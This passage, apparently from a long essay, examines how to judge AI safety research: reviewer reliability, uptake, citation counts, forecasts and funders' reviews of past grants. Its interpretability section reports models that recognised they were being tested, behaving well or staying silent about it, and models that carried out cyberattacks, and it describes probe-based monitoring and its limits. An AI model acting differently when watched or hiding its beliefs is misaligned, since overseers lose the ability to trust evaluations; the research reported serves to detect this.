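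Some studies report much better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that experts reviewing applications for a European Union research program mostly agreed, even before they met. The researchers thought the high quality of the applications might be part of the reason. But reviewers can give similar scores and still be unable to tell good applications from bad ones. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied four Norwegian funders. The Foundation Dam had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability, because most applications received similar scores and there was little difference between them to detect.

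### How many judges are enough

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals, as judges in general see them. The rest comes from the particular judge: their tastes, their mistakes, or the mood they were in that day. When several judges score the same proposal, these personal differences partly cancel out, and the average is more reliable than any one score. The Spearman–Brown formula describes by how much. If one judge's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k judges is

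R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If one judge's reliability is 0.2, then for every unit of variance that judges share, four units are personal. Averaging five judges' scores reduces the personal part to 4/5, or 0.8 units, and leaves the shared part at 1. The reliability of the average is therefore 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56.

| Reliability of one judge | Three judges | Five judges | Twelve judges | Judges needed for 0.75 |
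|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 7 |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Many studies of grant review have found values in the range of these rows, and an early study of the US National Science Foundation found some as high as 0.37. Hesselberg and colleagues analyzed 134,991 reviews and estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. At those levels, funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. Forscher and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 medical proposals and found reliabilities close to those in the first row, with 0.2 for three reviewers and 0.5 for twelve.

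The *TASTE* results fit the lower part of this range. If scores follow a bell curve, two judges with reliability r agree on which of two proposals is better with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. An agreement rate of 53% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, and 68% to about 0.54. The first figure is very uncertain, and the true value could be as high as 0.25. Still, safety researchers judging short proposals seem roughly as consistent as medical researchers, and a panel of three would be too small in either field.

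Baig and colleagues tested averaging by combining each strongly confident judge's initial scores with those of the discussion partner. Agreement with other judges was 57%, compared with 59% for the confident judge alone. They took this as a sign that discussion adds something that averaging can't. But 44 comparisons were too few to settle the question, because by the formula, adding one judge should have raised agreement by only about two percentage points.

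The formula also assumes that the judges are independent. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, was common to all reviewers. Averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers with each other, which may have brought their scores closer without making them more reliable. A panel should therefore record each judge's scores before the judges meet.

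Choosing judges with more specialized knowledge would not necessarily help. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than others, perhaps because they noticed more things to argue about. Reviewers with more responsibility for studying an application in depth disagreed roughly 6% less. Training judges to be equally strict would also do little to reduce disagreement, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in it. If the same holds in AI safety, a funder would do better to pay for more judges and more hours of their time.

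Judges agree most about what is easiest to check. Of the criteria Forscher and colleagues examined, reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because they could count publications and past grants. A panel would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on the significance of the research. Navaie reports an agreement score of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) for a checklist of good research practice that he applied to eight alignment papers. A checklist can establish whether a paper reports its failures, but not whether its question was worth asking. New research leads have short records, so a panel judging them has to rely mostly on the criteria where judges agree least.

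Large panels take a lot of time. If twelve judges each spent two hours on each of Catalyze Impact's eleven organizations, they would spend 264 hours in total, more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. The judges would have to be experienced researchers, and the field already has too few of them to supervise its junior staff.

### When the judges share the same assumptions

Adding judges removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If all the judges wrongly believe a certain kind of research is useless, a panel of a hundred will make the same mistake as a panel of five, with more confidence. Suppose half of the variance that judges' ratings share reflects the real quality of the agendas, and the other half reflects assumptions common in the field. Then even the average rating from an infinitely large panel, with a reliability of 1, would correlate with real quality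 at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

This is a realistic worry in AI safety, where many people have been through the same few programs. All ten judges in *TASTE* came from MATS or Constellation. Their instructions described a top-scoring proposal as one that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and the proposals grew out of projects suggested by Anthropic and two organizations with similar interests. Their agreement rate therefore measures how much people in one part of the field agree about their own kind of research. It is weak evidence of how such a panel would judge an agenda based on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues reached a wider group, but they mainly invited people who had published in the areas on their list. They asked respondents to name missing areas, but respondents could score only the areas already listed.

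One remedy is to bring in outsiders. The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of research from independent experts, mostly in economics and quantitative social science, and has published 37 sets. One set covered a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, which found broad agreement among experts about what AI companies should do to make their systems safer. Both evaluators rated the survey highly but questioned the agreement. One asked whether the respondents were disproportionately people who already shared the priorities of AI safety. The other noted that some of the practices came from the companies whose staff then approved of them. Someone inside the field might not have thought to make these useful criticisms.

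Getting outsiders to judge technical proposals is harder. In April 2026 The Unjournal asked its team whether it should do more work on AI. Its *Response Synthesis* (2026) records broad reluctance to expand into technical AI safety. One of the nine people who replied was "very much opposed to trying to compete on this", and another doubted that there was a useful niche beside existing conferences and a new journal for alignment research. Several preferred economics, where they had more expertise. Evaluators were also hard enough to find that three people wanted to publish an evaluation even when only one evaluator had agreed to take part. This is a reasonable way to publish a critique quickly, but a single reviewer's score is too unreliable for comparing research leads.

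The team suggested ways to make outside review easier, including paying more, booking evaluators' time before choosing the paper, and asking reviewers to spend one hour on a single question that a paper's argument depends on. The last option could suit safety panels well. In *TASTE*, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, and a machine learning researcher with no ties to AI safety could often give an informed opinion on whether a technique is likely to work on other models. The same researcher would be less help with the 21% that came from different priorities, because technical knowledge can't settle those.

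## The case for waiting to see what other researchers use

The main argument for judging a research lead by uptake is that researchers have a reason to choose carefully which methods they build on. They may spend months on another team's method, and they lose that time if it turns out to be useless. A panel judge loses nothing by giving a weak proposal a high score. The judges in *TASTE*, for example, would never have to work on the proposals they liked.

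Users also learn things that a panel reading a plan can't. They run the code, perhaps on a model the original team never tried, and find out whether it works. They also take some account of duplication without being asked. If program A's four teams publish the same tests for deception as an established laboratory, most people will probably use the laboratory's version.

People who use a team's work have their own aims, which may have little to do with reducing risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, is widely used, but whether it makes AI safer is still unsettled. Use by others is therefore better evidence that a team can produce something useful than that its agenda matters.

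### What different kinds of use cost

A researcher can cite a paper without having read it, but an AI company that relies on an outside tool to test a new model risks making a bad decision about releasing it. The table lists five kinds of use, roughly in order of how much effort or risk each involves for the user.

| Kind of use | Cost to the user | Where to look for it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
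| Passing citation | A few minutes | Citation databases | Whether the work influenced anyone; use in forum posts and software |
| Replication | Days to months of work | Papers, code repositories, forum posts | Attempts that nobody published, especially failures |
| Extension by an unaffiliated group | Months, and a share of the group's own agenda | The methods sections of later papers | Hidden ties between the groups; borrowing without credit |
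| Tool used in a company's or government's model evaluation | Staff time, and the risk of a wrong decision about a model | Evaluation reports, and the system cards that developers publish with new models | Internal use that a company keeps secret |
| Changed policy | A public commitment that is hard to reverse | Laws, official documents, company safety policies | Which of many influences caused the change |

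People often repeat an experiment because they doubt the result, so a replication attempt shows only that somebody thought the claim worth checking. Whether the claim was right depends on the attempt's outcome. If the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study are typical, most safety teams have no replication attempts to record.

The order also reflects only how much users have at stake, and some of them are poor judges. A legislator who bases a bill on a policy memo takes a bigger risk than a graduate student who extends an algorithm, but the student is more likely to notice a mistake in the work.

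It can take some investigation to tell whether an extension of a method counts as outside use. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A post on the forum LessWrong then described an improved version, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented a third version, the J++ lens, which includes the R-lens improvement and discards some of the noisy data that had blurred the original. An evaluator who checked only journals and conference papers could miss all of this work, which appeared on a company website, a forum and sites for sharing code and models. But the J++ lens wouldn't count as outside use of the J-lens, because it came from Anthropic's own fellowship program and Jack Lindsey worked on both. An evaluator would need to know who wrote the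 LessWrong post before counting the R-lens.

### Forecasting use before it happens

The obvious drawback of judging a research agenda by its uptake is having to wait for other researchers to use it. In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, tried to avoid the wait by predicting uptake for 18 AI safety proposals that were then seeking donations. The person who published the results disclosed working for FutureSearch, which has a commercial interest in donors finding such forecasts useful.

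Under FutureSearch's definition, a project succeeds if public records show by the end of 2028 that a named outsider has given up or risked something of value by relying on work the project produced after August 1, 2026. Passing citations and attention on social media do not count. FutureSearch wrote a specific version of this definition for each proposal, then had its AI forecaster estimate the chance of success if a donor gave none, part or all of the money. The forecaster read an average of 39 web pages per proposal and did not contact the applicants.

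| Proposal | What would count as success | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US listed on its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Apart Research | Two unaffiliated safety groups or researchers build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% |
| Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust* | Two safety groups or researchers adopt his work on "tiling agents" | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |
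| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognized safety groups or researchers adopt two of the camp's outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the projects, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Getting two AI companies or government institutes to use a tool in official evaluations is much harder than getting two researchers to build on a paper, so Transluce's 31% could be the more impressive forecast. Apart Research's criterion also seems to allow a citation, although the general rule excludes passing citations.

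The forecasts for Timaeus show why donors should look at the difference a donation makes as well as the chance of success. Of the five research projects in the table, Timaeus had the best chance of success without the donation and the smallest gain from full funding. Its methods already have users, or soon will, whatever this donor does. But the forecasts only cover whether a project reaches two users, so they leave out some of what the money might achieve. If the donation raised the number of outside groups using the methods from five to fifteen, Timaeus would meet the criterion either way and the forecast would not change.

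Nobody can check the forecasts until the end of 2028, and even then 18 proposals will be too few to test them severely. Assuming no donation, the probabilities add up to about six expected successes, and if the outcomes are independent, anything from three to nine would be compatible with that. Programs could use the criterion even if the forecasts are poor. Before a cohort starts, a program could write down what its new teams would have to get outsiders to do, and by when, and anyone could later check whether they did it.

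### What is wrong with counting citations

After two years, few new teams will have tools that a company uses in its model evaluations, but most will have some citations. Programs such as MATS report citations because citation counts are easy to collect.

Many citations mean very little. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed 9,380 researchers across many fields about 17,154 citations in their own papers. In 54% of cases, the cited work had influenced them little or not at all. Such citations were concentrated among lightly cited papers, and almost every new team's papers are lightly cited at first. So probably fewer than 23 of a new team's first 50 citations come from researchers whom its work influenced more than a little.

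A very high citation count is more informative, since the same survey found that researchers read highly cited papers more closely and were more influenced by them. But the count itself is partly responsible for this. When the survey showed respondents that a paper had few citations, they thought less of its quality than when the number was hidden. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes the resulting feedback loop. Researchers can't read everything, so they start with the most cited papers, which then collect still more citations. This can keep a topic fashionable for years.

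AI writing tools probably strengthen the effect. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references produced by ten language models. The median citation count for each model's genuine references was between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the four fields studied. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors chose for the same type of citation. A researcher who lets a model fill in the references is therefore less likely to cite a new team, even when that team's work would be the better source.

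Citation counts also depend on how many people work on a subject. Suppose one subject produces 500 papers a year and another produces 25, and a new team in each develops a method good enough that a tenth of the papers cite it. One team gets 50 citations a year and the other gets two or three. Evaluators can correct for this by comparing each paper with others from the same subject and year. In AI safety, they would first have to decide which papers count as the same subject. Timaeus's work, for example, would look obscure if grouped with interpretability, but there would be almost nothing to compare it with if it had its own category.

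Small communities create the opposite problem, because their members can produce a respectable citation count by citing each other. If ten teams each publish two papers a year and every paper cites the other nine teams once, each team receives 18 citations a year even if nobody outside the group reads its work. AI safety is especially prone to this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers, company staff and funders often share offices, friends and homes in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Excluding a team's citations of its own work would still leave those from its mentors, former colleagues and people in the same fellowship. These people may use the team's method sincerely and understand it better than anyone, but they also had reasons to try it that a stranger would not have had.

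### New ideas take longer to catch on

Citations take years to arrive, and the delay is longest for unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers published in 2001 for 15 years. To measure novelty, they looked for pairs of journals in each paper's reference list that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair scored 1 minus the similarity between the two journals, based on which other journals researchers cite alongside them, so pairs from distant subjects scored closer to 1. A paper's novelty was the sum of these scores.

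About 89% of papers had no new pairs. Papers in the top 1% of their field for novelty had 57% higher odds than ordinary papers of being among the most cited 1% after 15 years, but they were also more likely to be in the bottom tenth for citations. When citations were counted over less than three years, these novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. A 2004 microscopy method that later helped researchers map the brain did not reach the top 1% for citations in biology until 2012.

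The highly novel papers eventually succeeded mostly through citations from other fields. After 15 years, they had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by outsiders, but no clear advantage within their own field, where they had been at a disadvantage for the first seven years. An evaluator who asked only AI safety researchers whether they used a team's work could miss this kind of success.

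Still, a team can't take a lack of citations as a sign of originality. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a major hit, 57% higher odds give a highly novel paper only about a 1.6% chance. The measure also leaves out the most neglected ideas, because Wang and colleagues counted a new pairing only if another paper repeated it within three years.

Some papers take much longer to attract citations. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers for ones that researchers ignored for years and then cited heavily. They plotted each paper's citations per year and drew a straight line from the year of publication to the peak. For each year in between, they subtracted the actual citations from the line's value and divided the result by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum of these results is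 the paper's "beauty coefficient". A paper with no citations until ten years after publication, when it gets 50, scores 225, enough for the top 1% of all papers. A paper whose citations rise steadily to the peak scores zero.

The scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, was not widely cited until 2002. For about 80% of the most extreme cases, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional and that short-term citation counts are a poor measure of impact. Most papers had low scores, however, and their citations usually peaked early and then declined. A funder who ignored papers with few early citations would usually be right, but might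 miss some of the most important ones.

Practical use may not have the same delay. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that among papers that patents eventually cited, novel ones received their first patent citation sooner than others. The suggested reason is that they covered less popular topics and competed with fewer papers for inventors' attention. If AI safety works the same way, companies might adopt an original team's tool before other researchers start citing its papers. That would be a good reason to look, even in the first few years, for use that takes substantial effort or money. But the evidence comes from biomedicine, and patents have no close equivalent in safety research.

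Wang and colleagues, in a summary for VoxEU, recommended using several indicators and citation windows longer than the usual two or three years. This advice is hard to follow in AI safety. A team that starts in 2026 would not have its 15-year citation count until 2041, years after the date by which Hobbhahn thought transformative AI could arrive. FutureSearch's deadline gives projects 29 months, which is within the period when Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were at a disadvantage.

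### How a popular agenda lost some of its supporters

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model in detail, shows what we can and can't learn about an agenda from its uptake. Many researchers had taken it up by early 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the subject's unsolved questions, had contributors from at least 15 organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and two companies founded by MATS alumni. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on this kind of research. That is a large number given that technical AI safety organizations had about 600 full-time staff by McAleese's estimate.

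Much of the effort went into sparse autoencoders. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hoped that each entry would match a recognizable concept. A complete dictionary might let them identify the concepts a model was using.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. The team first measured progress by how closely the reconstruction matched the model's original internal state and how few active features it needed. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how useful a lower error was. It then tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, expecting them to produce classifiers that coped better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept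 they were looking for. Sparse autoencoders did help reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from complete reverse engineering to practical safety problems. They had decided that sparse autoencoders were not useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. They still regarded ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several, but thought that most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

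One of their examples came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model misbehaved in 0% of its existing alignment tests, because it had become good at noticing when it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's internal state on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda pointed out that this crude trick had worked when the ambitious methods had not helped.

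A year later, on December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons had more to do with new needs than with disappointment. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may not notice when something is wrong. Several models had also misbehaved in ways that called for an investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

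Uptake may have misled the field, since hundreds of person-years went into an approach that two of its leading teams no longer put first. The researchers spent their own time on it, but perhaps they gave up little by doing so. A fellow who chose a popular topic got a stipend, a well-known mentor and a better chance of a job, whether or not the technique reduced any risk. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the attractions: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. If he is right, many researchers took up the approach because a few people favoured it.

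The other reading is that the field got useful tools out of this work, though often not the ones it set out to build. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes, simple detectors that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an internal state in English and another to rebuild the state from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to Lindsey, tools that turn internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although they aren't reliable enough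 to be the main defense. Interest has spread beyond AI companies. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed two analysts at the bank Barclays about their own method of monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability.

Both readings are partly right, because they concern different things. Interpretability as a whole trained researchers to work with a model's internal state, and companies now depend on that skill. Sparse autoencoders were one technique within it. In 2024 an evaluator who counted papers would probably have ranked them far above a vector calculated from two prompts, yet it was the vector that helped Anthropic when its alignment tests stopped working. In this case, use in a real model evaluation was a better guide than popularity among researchers, but it came later. Anthropic was also partly using its own work,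 so OpenAI's probes are clearer evidence that the general approach is useful to more than one company.

Even a company's decision to rely on a tool doesn't establish how well the tool works. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026) warned that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. OpenAI's engineers can count the incidents their probes catch, but to estimate how many the probes miss, they have to plant misbehavior themselves or find it by other means.

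## The case for funders grading their past grants

A funder often hears about results that never appear in papers or public evaluation reports. A team may tell its grantmaker that an experiment failed, or that a company is trying its tool in confidence. Muehlhauser says the advantages of working at Coefficient Giving include private information about grantees and a decade of watching what its grants did and didn't achieve.

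The funder also has the original application. Suppose a team asked for six months' salary to test whether a method works on large models, and found that it doesn't. Hardly anyone will cite the result, but a funder who rereads the application can see that the team did what it promised and saved other researchers from running the same test.

Finally, the funder can act on its own grade. A funder who thinks a grant went badly can decline to renew it, whereas a panel's low score has no effect until a funder acts on it. When Coefficient Giving reviews past grantees for renewal, it tries to expand the best performers.

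### Twenty-three grants, two years later

These advantages are only useful if the funder reviews its past grants. In 2021 an outsider, Nuño Sempere, did this for the Long-Term Future Fund. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* covers two rounds of grants made at least two years earlier. He excluded five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, leaving 23 worth $803,650. For each one, he briefly searched Google and two forums, then compared what he found with what one might have expected when the fund made the grant.

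| Result | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, six did worse, and there was too little information to judge the other six. Depending on how those six turned out, the share that met expectations could be from 48% to 74% of the grants, or from 41% to 76% of the money. The unclear grants were the largest on average.

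At first Sempere took a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The fund could have asked every grantee, which is a good argument for having funders do the grading. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done something similar.

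His scale would put a grant that did slightly better than expected in the same top row as one that started an important new line of research. This is a drawback if a few projects produce most of the value.

Sempere published his reasoning for only two of the grants, and neither was for research. One paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos' average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he didn't know whether any viewers had become researchers or donors. The other gave $50,000 to a community center in Moscow. Sempere didn't speak Russian, so he relied largely on the organizer's account of the grant, and he judged that it had been as successful as expected.

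He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful, and otherwise kept it private. Many grantees had taken sensible risks that didn't work out, and he thought a negative public review could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. That is a decent reason, but keeping the review private also means readers can't correct his mistakes as they corrected McAleese's list of organizations.

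### What funders have published since

Funders have published a few reviews of their own grants since then. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Scott Alexander went one by one through about $3 million of grants he had made in two rounds. Most had nothing to do with AI, but the review shows the problems a conscientious funder runs into. He depended on grantees to send him updates, and some never did. One startup trying to make human eggs and sperm from other cells reported technical progress that he couldn't assess, and the only evaluator he trusted to understand it had recently founded a competitor.

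Alexander found science grants the hardest to judge. One paid for a survey on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. The survey was published, but he still couldn't tell whether it would lead to more such trials. Lobbying groups impressed him most, though he suspected that lobbyists might just be better than scientists at sounding successful. An AI safety funder comparing a policy group with a research team like Timaeus should worry about this too.

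Manifund has retrospectively graded its funding of the Timaeus agenda. Manifund is a nonprofit that gives experts, whom it calls regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to pass on to projects they choose. In 2023, four regrantors gave Hoogland and his colleagues a total of $143,200 to explore the agenda. Jesse Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), counted this among Manifund's successes. He judged the grant by its original purpose, which was to find out whether the agenda was worth pursuing, and concluded that it was. He cited the team's papers, its talks at leading AI companies, and what he saw as confirmation of the agenda's central idea that models develop in distinct stages during training.

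Richardson worked for Manifund, which was seeking donations for its next round of regrants, and he called his review a set of low-confidence "hot takes". He also wrote that he wasn't well placed to judge how likely the agenda was to succeed. He knew what the team had promised and done, but he had to rely on people who knew the subject to judge the value of the research, just as a panel's organizer would. Even the person who made a grant may disagree with the grade. Richardson was happy with $9,000 that two regrantors had given toward a survey of AI safety research, but one of them, Neel Nanda, was less sure it had been a particularly good use of the money.

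### Writing the expectations down first

Funders can easily decide afterwards that a grant did about as well as they expected. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, tried to prevent this by asking its grantmakers to attach forecasts to their recommendations. One forecast gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by the start of 2018. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 forecasts on subjects including vaccines and hens. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

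Prieto measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a grantmaker gives an 80% chance that a team will release a tool within a year, and a 30% chance that a company will adopt it. If the team releases the tool but no company adopts it, the errors are 0.2 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.065. If the team never releases the tool either, the first square becomes 0.64 and the score rises to 0.365. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.250.

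Open Philanthropy's Brier score was 0.217. A forecaster who gave every event a probability of either 68% or 32%, and whose events happened exactly that often, would expect about the same score, so the grantmakers knew only a little about what would happen.

Their calibration was good, except on the eight events they considered more than 90% likely, only slightly more than half of which happened. They were weaker at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. They scored 0.037 on a measure of this called resolution, where the maximum was 0.25. Muehlhauser's explanation was that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but good resolution takes research. Most of these forecasts had taken seconds or minutes.

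Even a perfect forecasting score would not show whether the grants did any good. Forecasts like these mostly cover events that someone can check within a few years, such as hiring staff or passing a milestone. In an internal document that Prieto quotes, Muehlhauser acknowledged that the funder might never know whether its grant had caused a grantee to succeed. It could at least find out whether its predictions had come true.

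### When the funder grades its own opinion

Some of the forecasts were about what the funder would think. One gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Suppose a funder renews 80% of its grants without looking at the research. A grantmaker who forecasts an 80% chance of renewal every time will be perfectly calibrated and score 0.16, which is better than 0.217, even if all the research is worthless. A forecast that a trusted expert will consider the work "very good" is better, but it still depends on whom the funder trusts.

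Grantmakers usually scored their own forecasts because they were in touch with the grantees. Prieto warned that they might have picked events that were easy to predict, or unknowingly settled ambiguous cases in their own favor. They often did the scoring while writing up a renewal, so they were judging the first grant while preparing a recommendation on the second. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, mainly because the grants might still come up for renewal, and there is no reason to think these forecasts were similar to the 743 that had been scored. A funder could easily fix part of this by asking a colleague with no stake in the grant to do the scoring.

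Relying on another funder's decision to grade a grant doesn't necessarily help. Manifund's staff did this with Timaeus in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), treating the nonprofit as if it were a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In 2026 it became part of Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited a fifth of that grant, $32 million, to Timaeus, a 53-fold "return". On this basis, the roughly $143,000 that Manifund's regrantors had given Timaeus had grown to $7.6 million, more than Manifund had ever spent on regranting.

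The one-fifth share is a guess, and crediting half to Timaeus would have made the return 133-fold. More importantly, Coefficient Giving was paying for what it hoped Resolution would do, so its grant isn't a finding about what Timaeus had achieved. The two funders' decisions also weren't independent. Hoogland told Manifund that because the first grant was public, other funders could see who was backing his work and why, and he was fairly sure this had helped him raise more. One of the four regrantors had been his mentor at MATS, and another was Kidd, its co-director.

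If every funder treats earlier grants as a sign of quality, a long list of donors may reflect only one person's judgement. A grade is more convincing if it is also based on how people not involved in the funding have used the work.

### Grading a billion dollars a year

Coefficient Giving's judgement matters most because it has by far the most money to give. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

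Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also now spend less time investigating each proposal, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. It is moving faster because its staff think transformative AI could arrive within a few years.

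Faster decisions make it more important to review grants afterwards, because a funder that checks less beforehand will have more mistakes to discover later. They may also make reviewing harder. If only two people took part in a decision and they wrote little down, a later evaluator may struggle to work out what they expected. Grants are also getting longer and larger. The forecasting and data organization Epoch AI received a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four. If grantmakers wait until the next renewal to review the work, the review could come as late as 2029.

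Outsiders can't infer a grade from whether a grantee gets more money. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why Coefficient Giving might think well of an organization that still lacks funds. For example, the organization may want other donors, or Coefficient Giving may not yet have had time to review its latest plans.

People disagree about whether there are too few grantmakers. Responding to Muehlhauser, Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and about 50 on funding it, or 28 for each grantmaker. Assuming about ten staff per organization, that is roughly three organizations each, and he thought one grantmaker could easily handle more, especially as many grants are renewals. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was the wrong ratio, since much of the job is finding people who don't work in the field yet and helping them start something. Even renewals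 can involve advice on hiring and strategy. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and argued that if there is plenty of money and a shortage of good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't just investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, replied that funders across AI safety already seemed to be investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression. Nobody in the discussion gave figures on how past grants had turned out, which would have helped settle the question. Aaron Scher wanted to see much more evidence that recruiting founders to start new projects works before he would consider becoming a grantmaker. A different critic thought Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and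 that publicly explaining what went wrong would do more good than hiring more people.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably has some of this evidence internally. But in 2025 it wrote that work on its own forecasting would be "less public", and it still referred readers to Prieto's 2022 report.

The pressure on grantmakers' time also explains why thorough reviews are rare. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $130,000 per working day. If that grantmaker spent two weeks grading Sempere's 23 grants, they would delay about $1.3 million in new grants, more than the 23 grants totaled. That is a poor use of time for a funder in a hurry, but two weeks spent finding out whether a $68 million grant is working would be much easier to justify.

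### Paying after the results

In retroactive funding, the funder grades a project after it has finished and pays what it judges the work was worth. Supporters hope that judging finished work will be easier than predicting which projects will succeed. But researchers need salaries before they have results.

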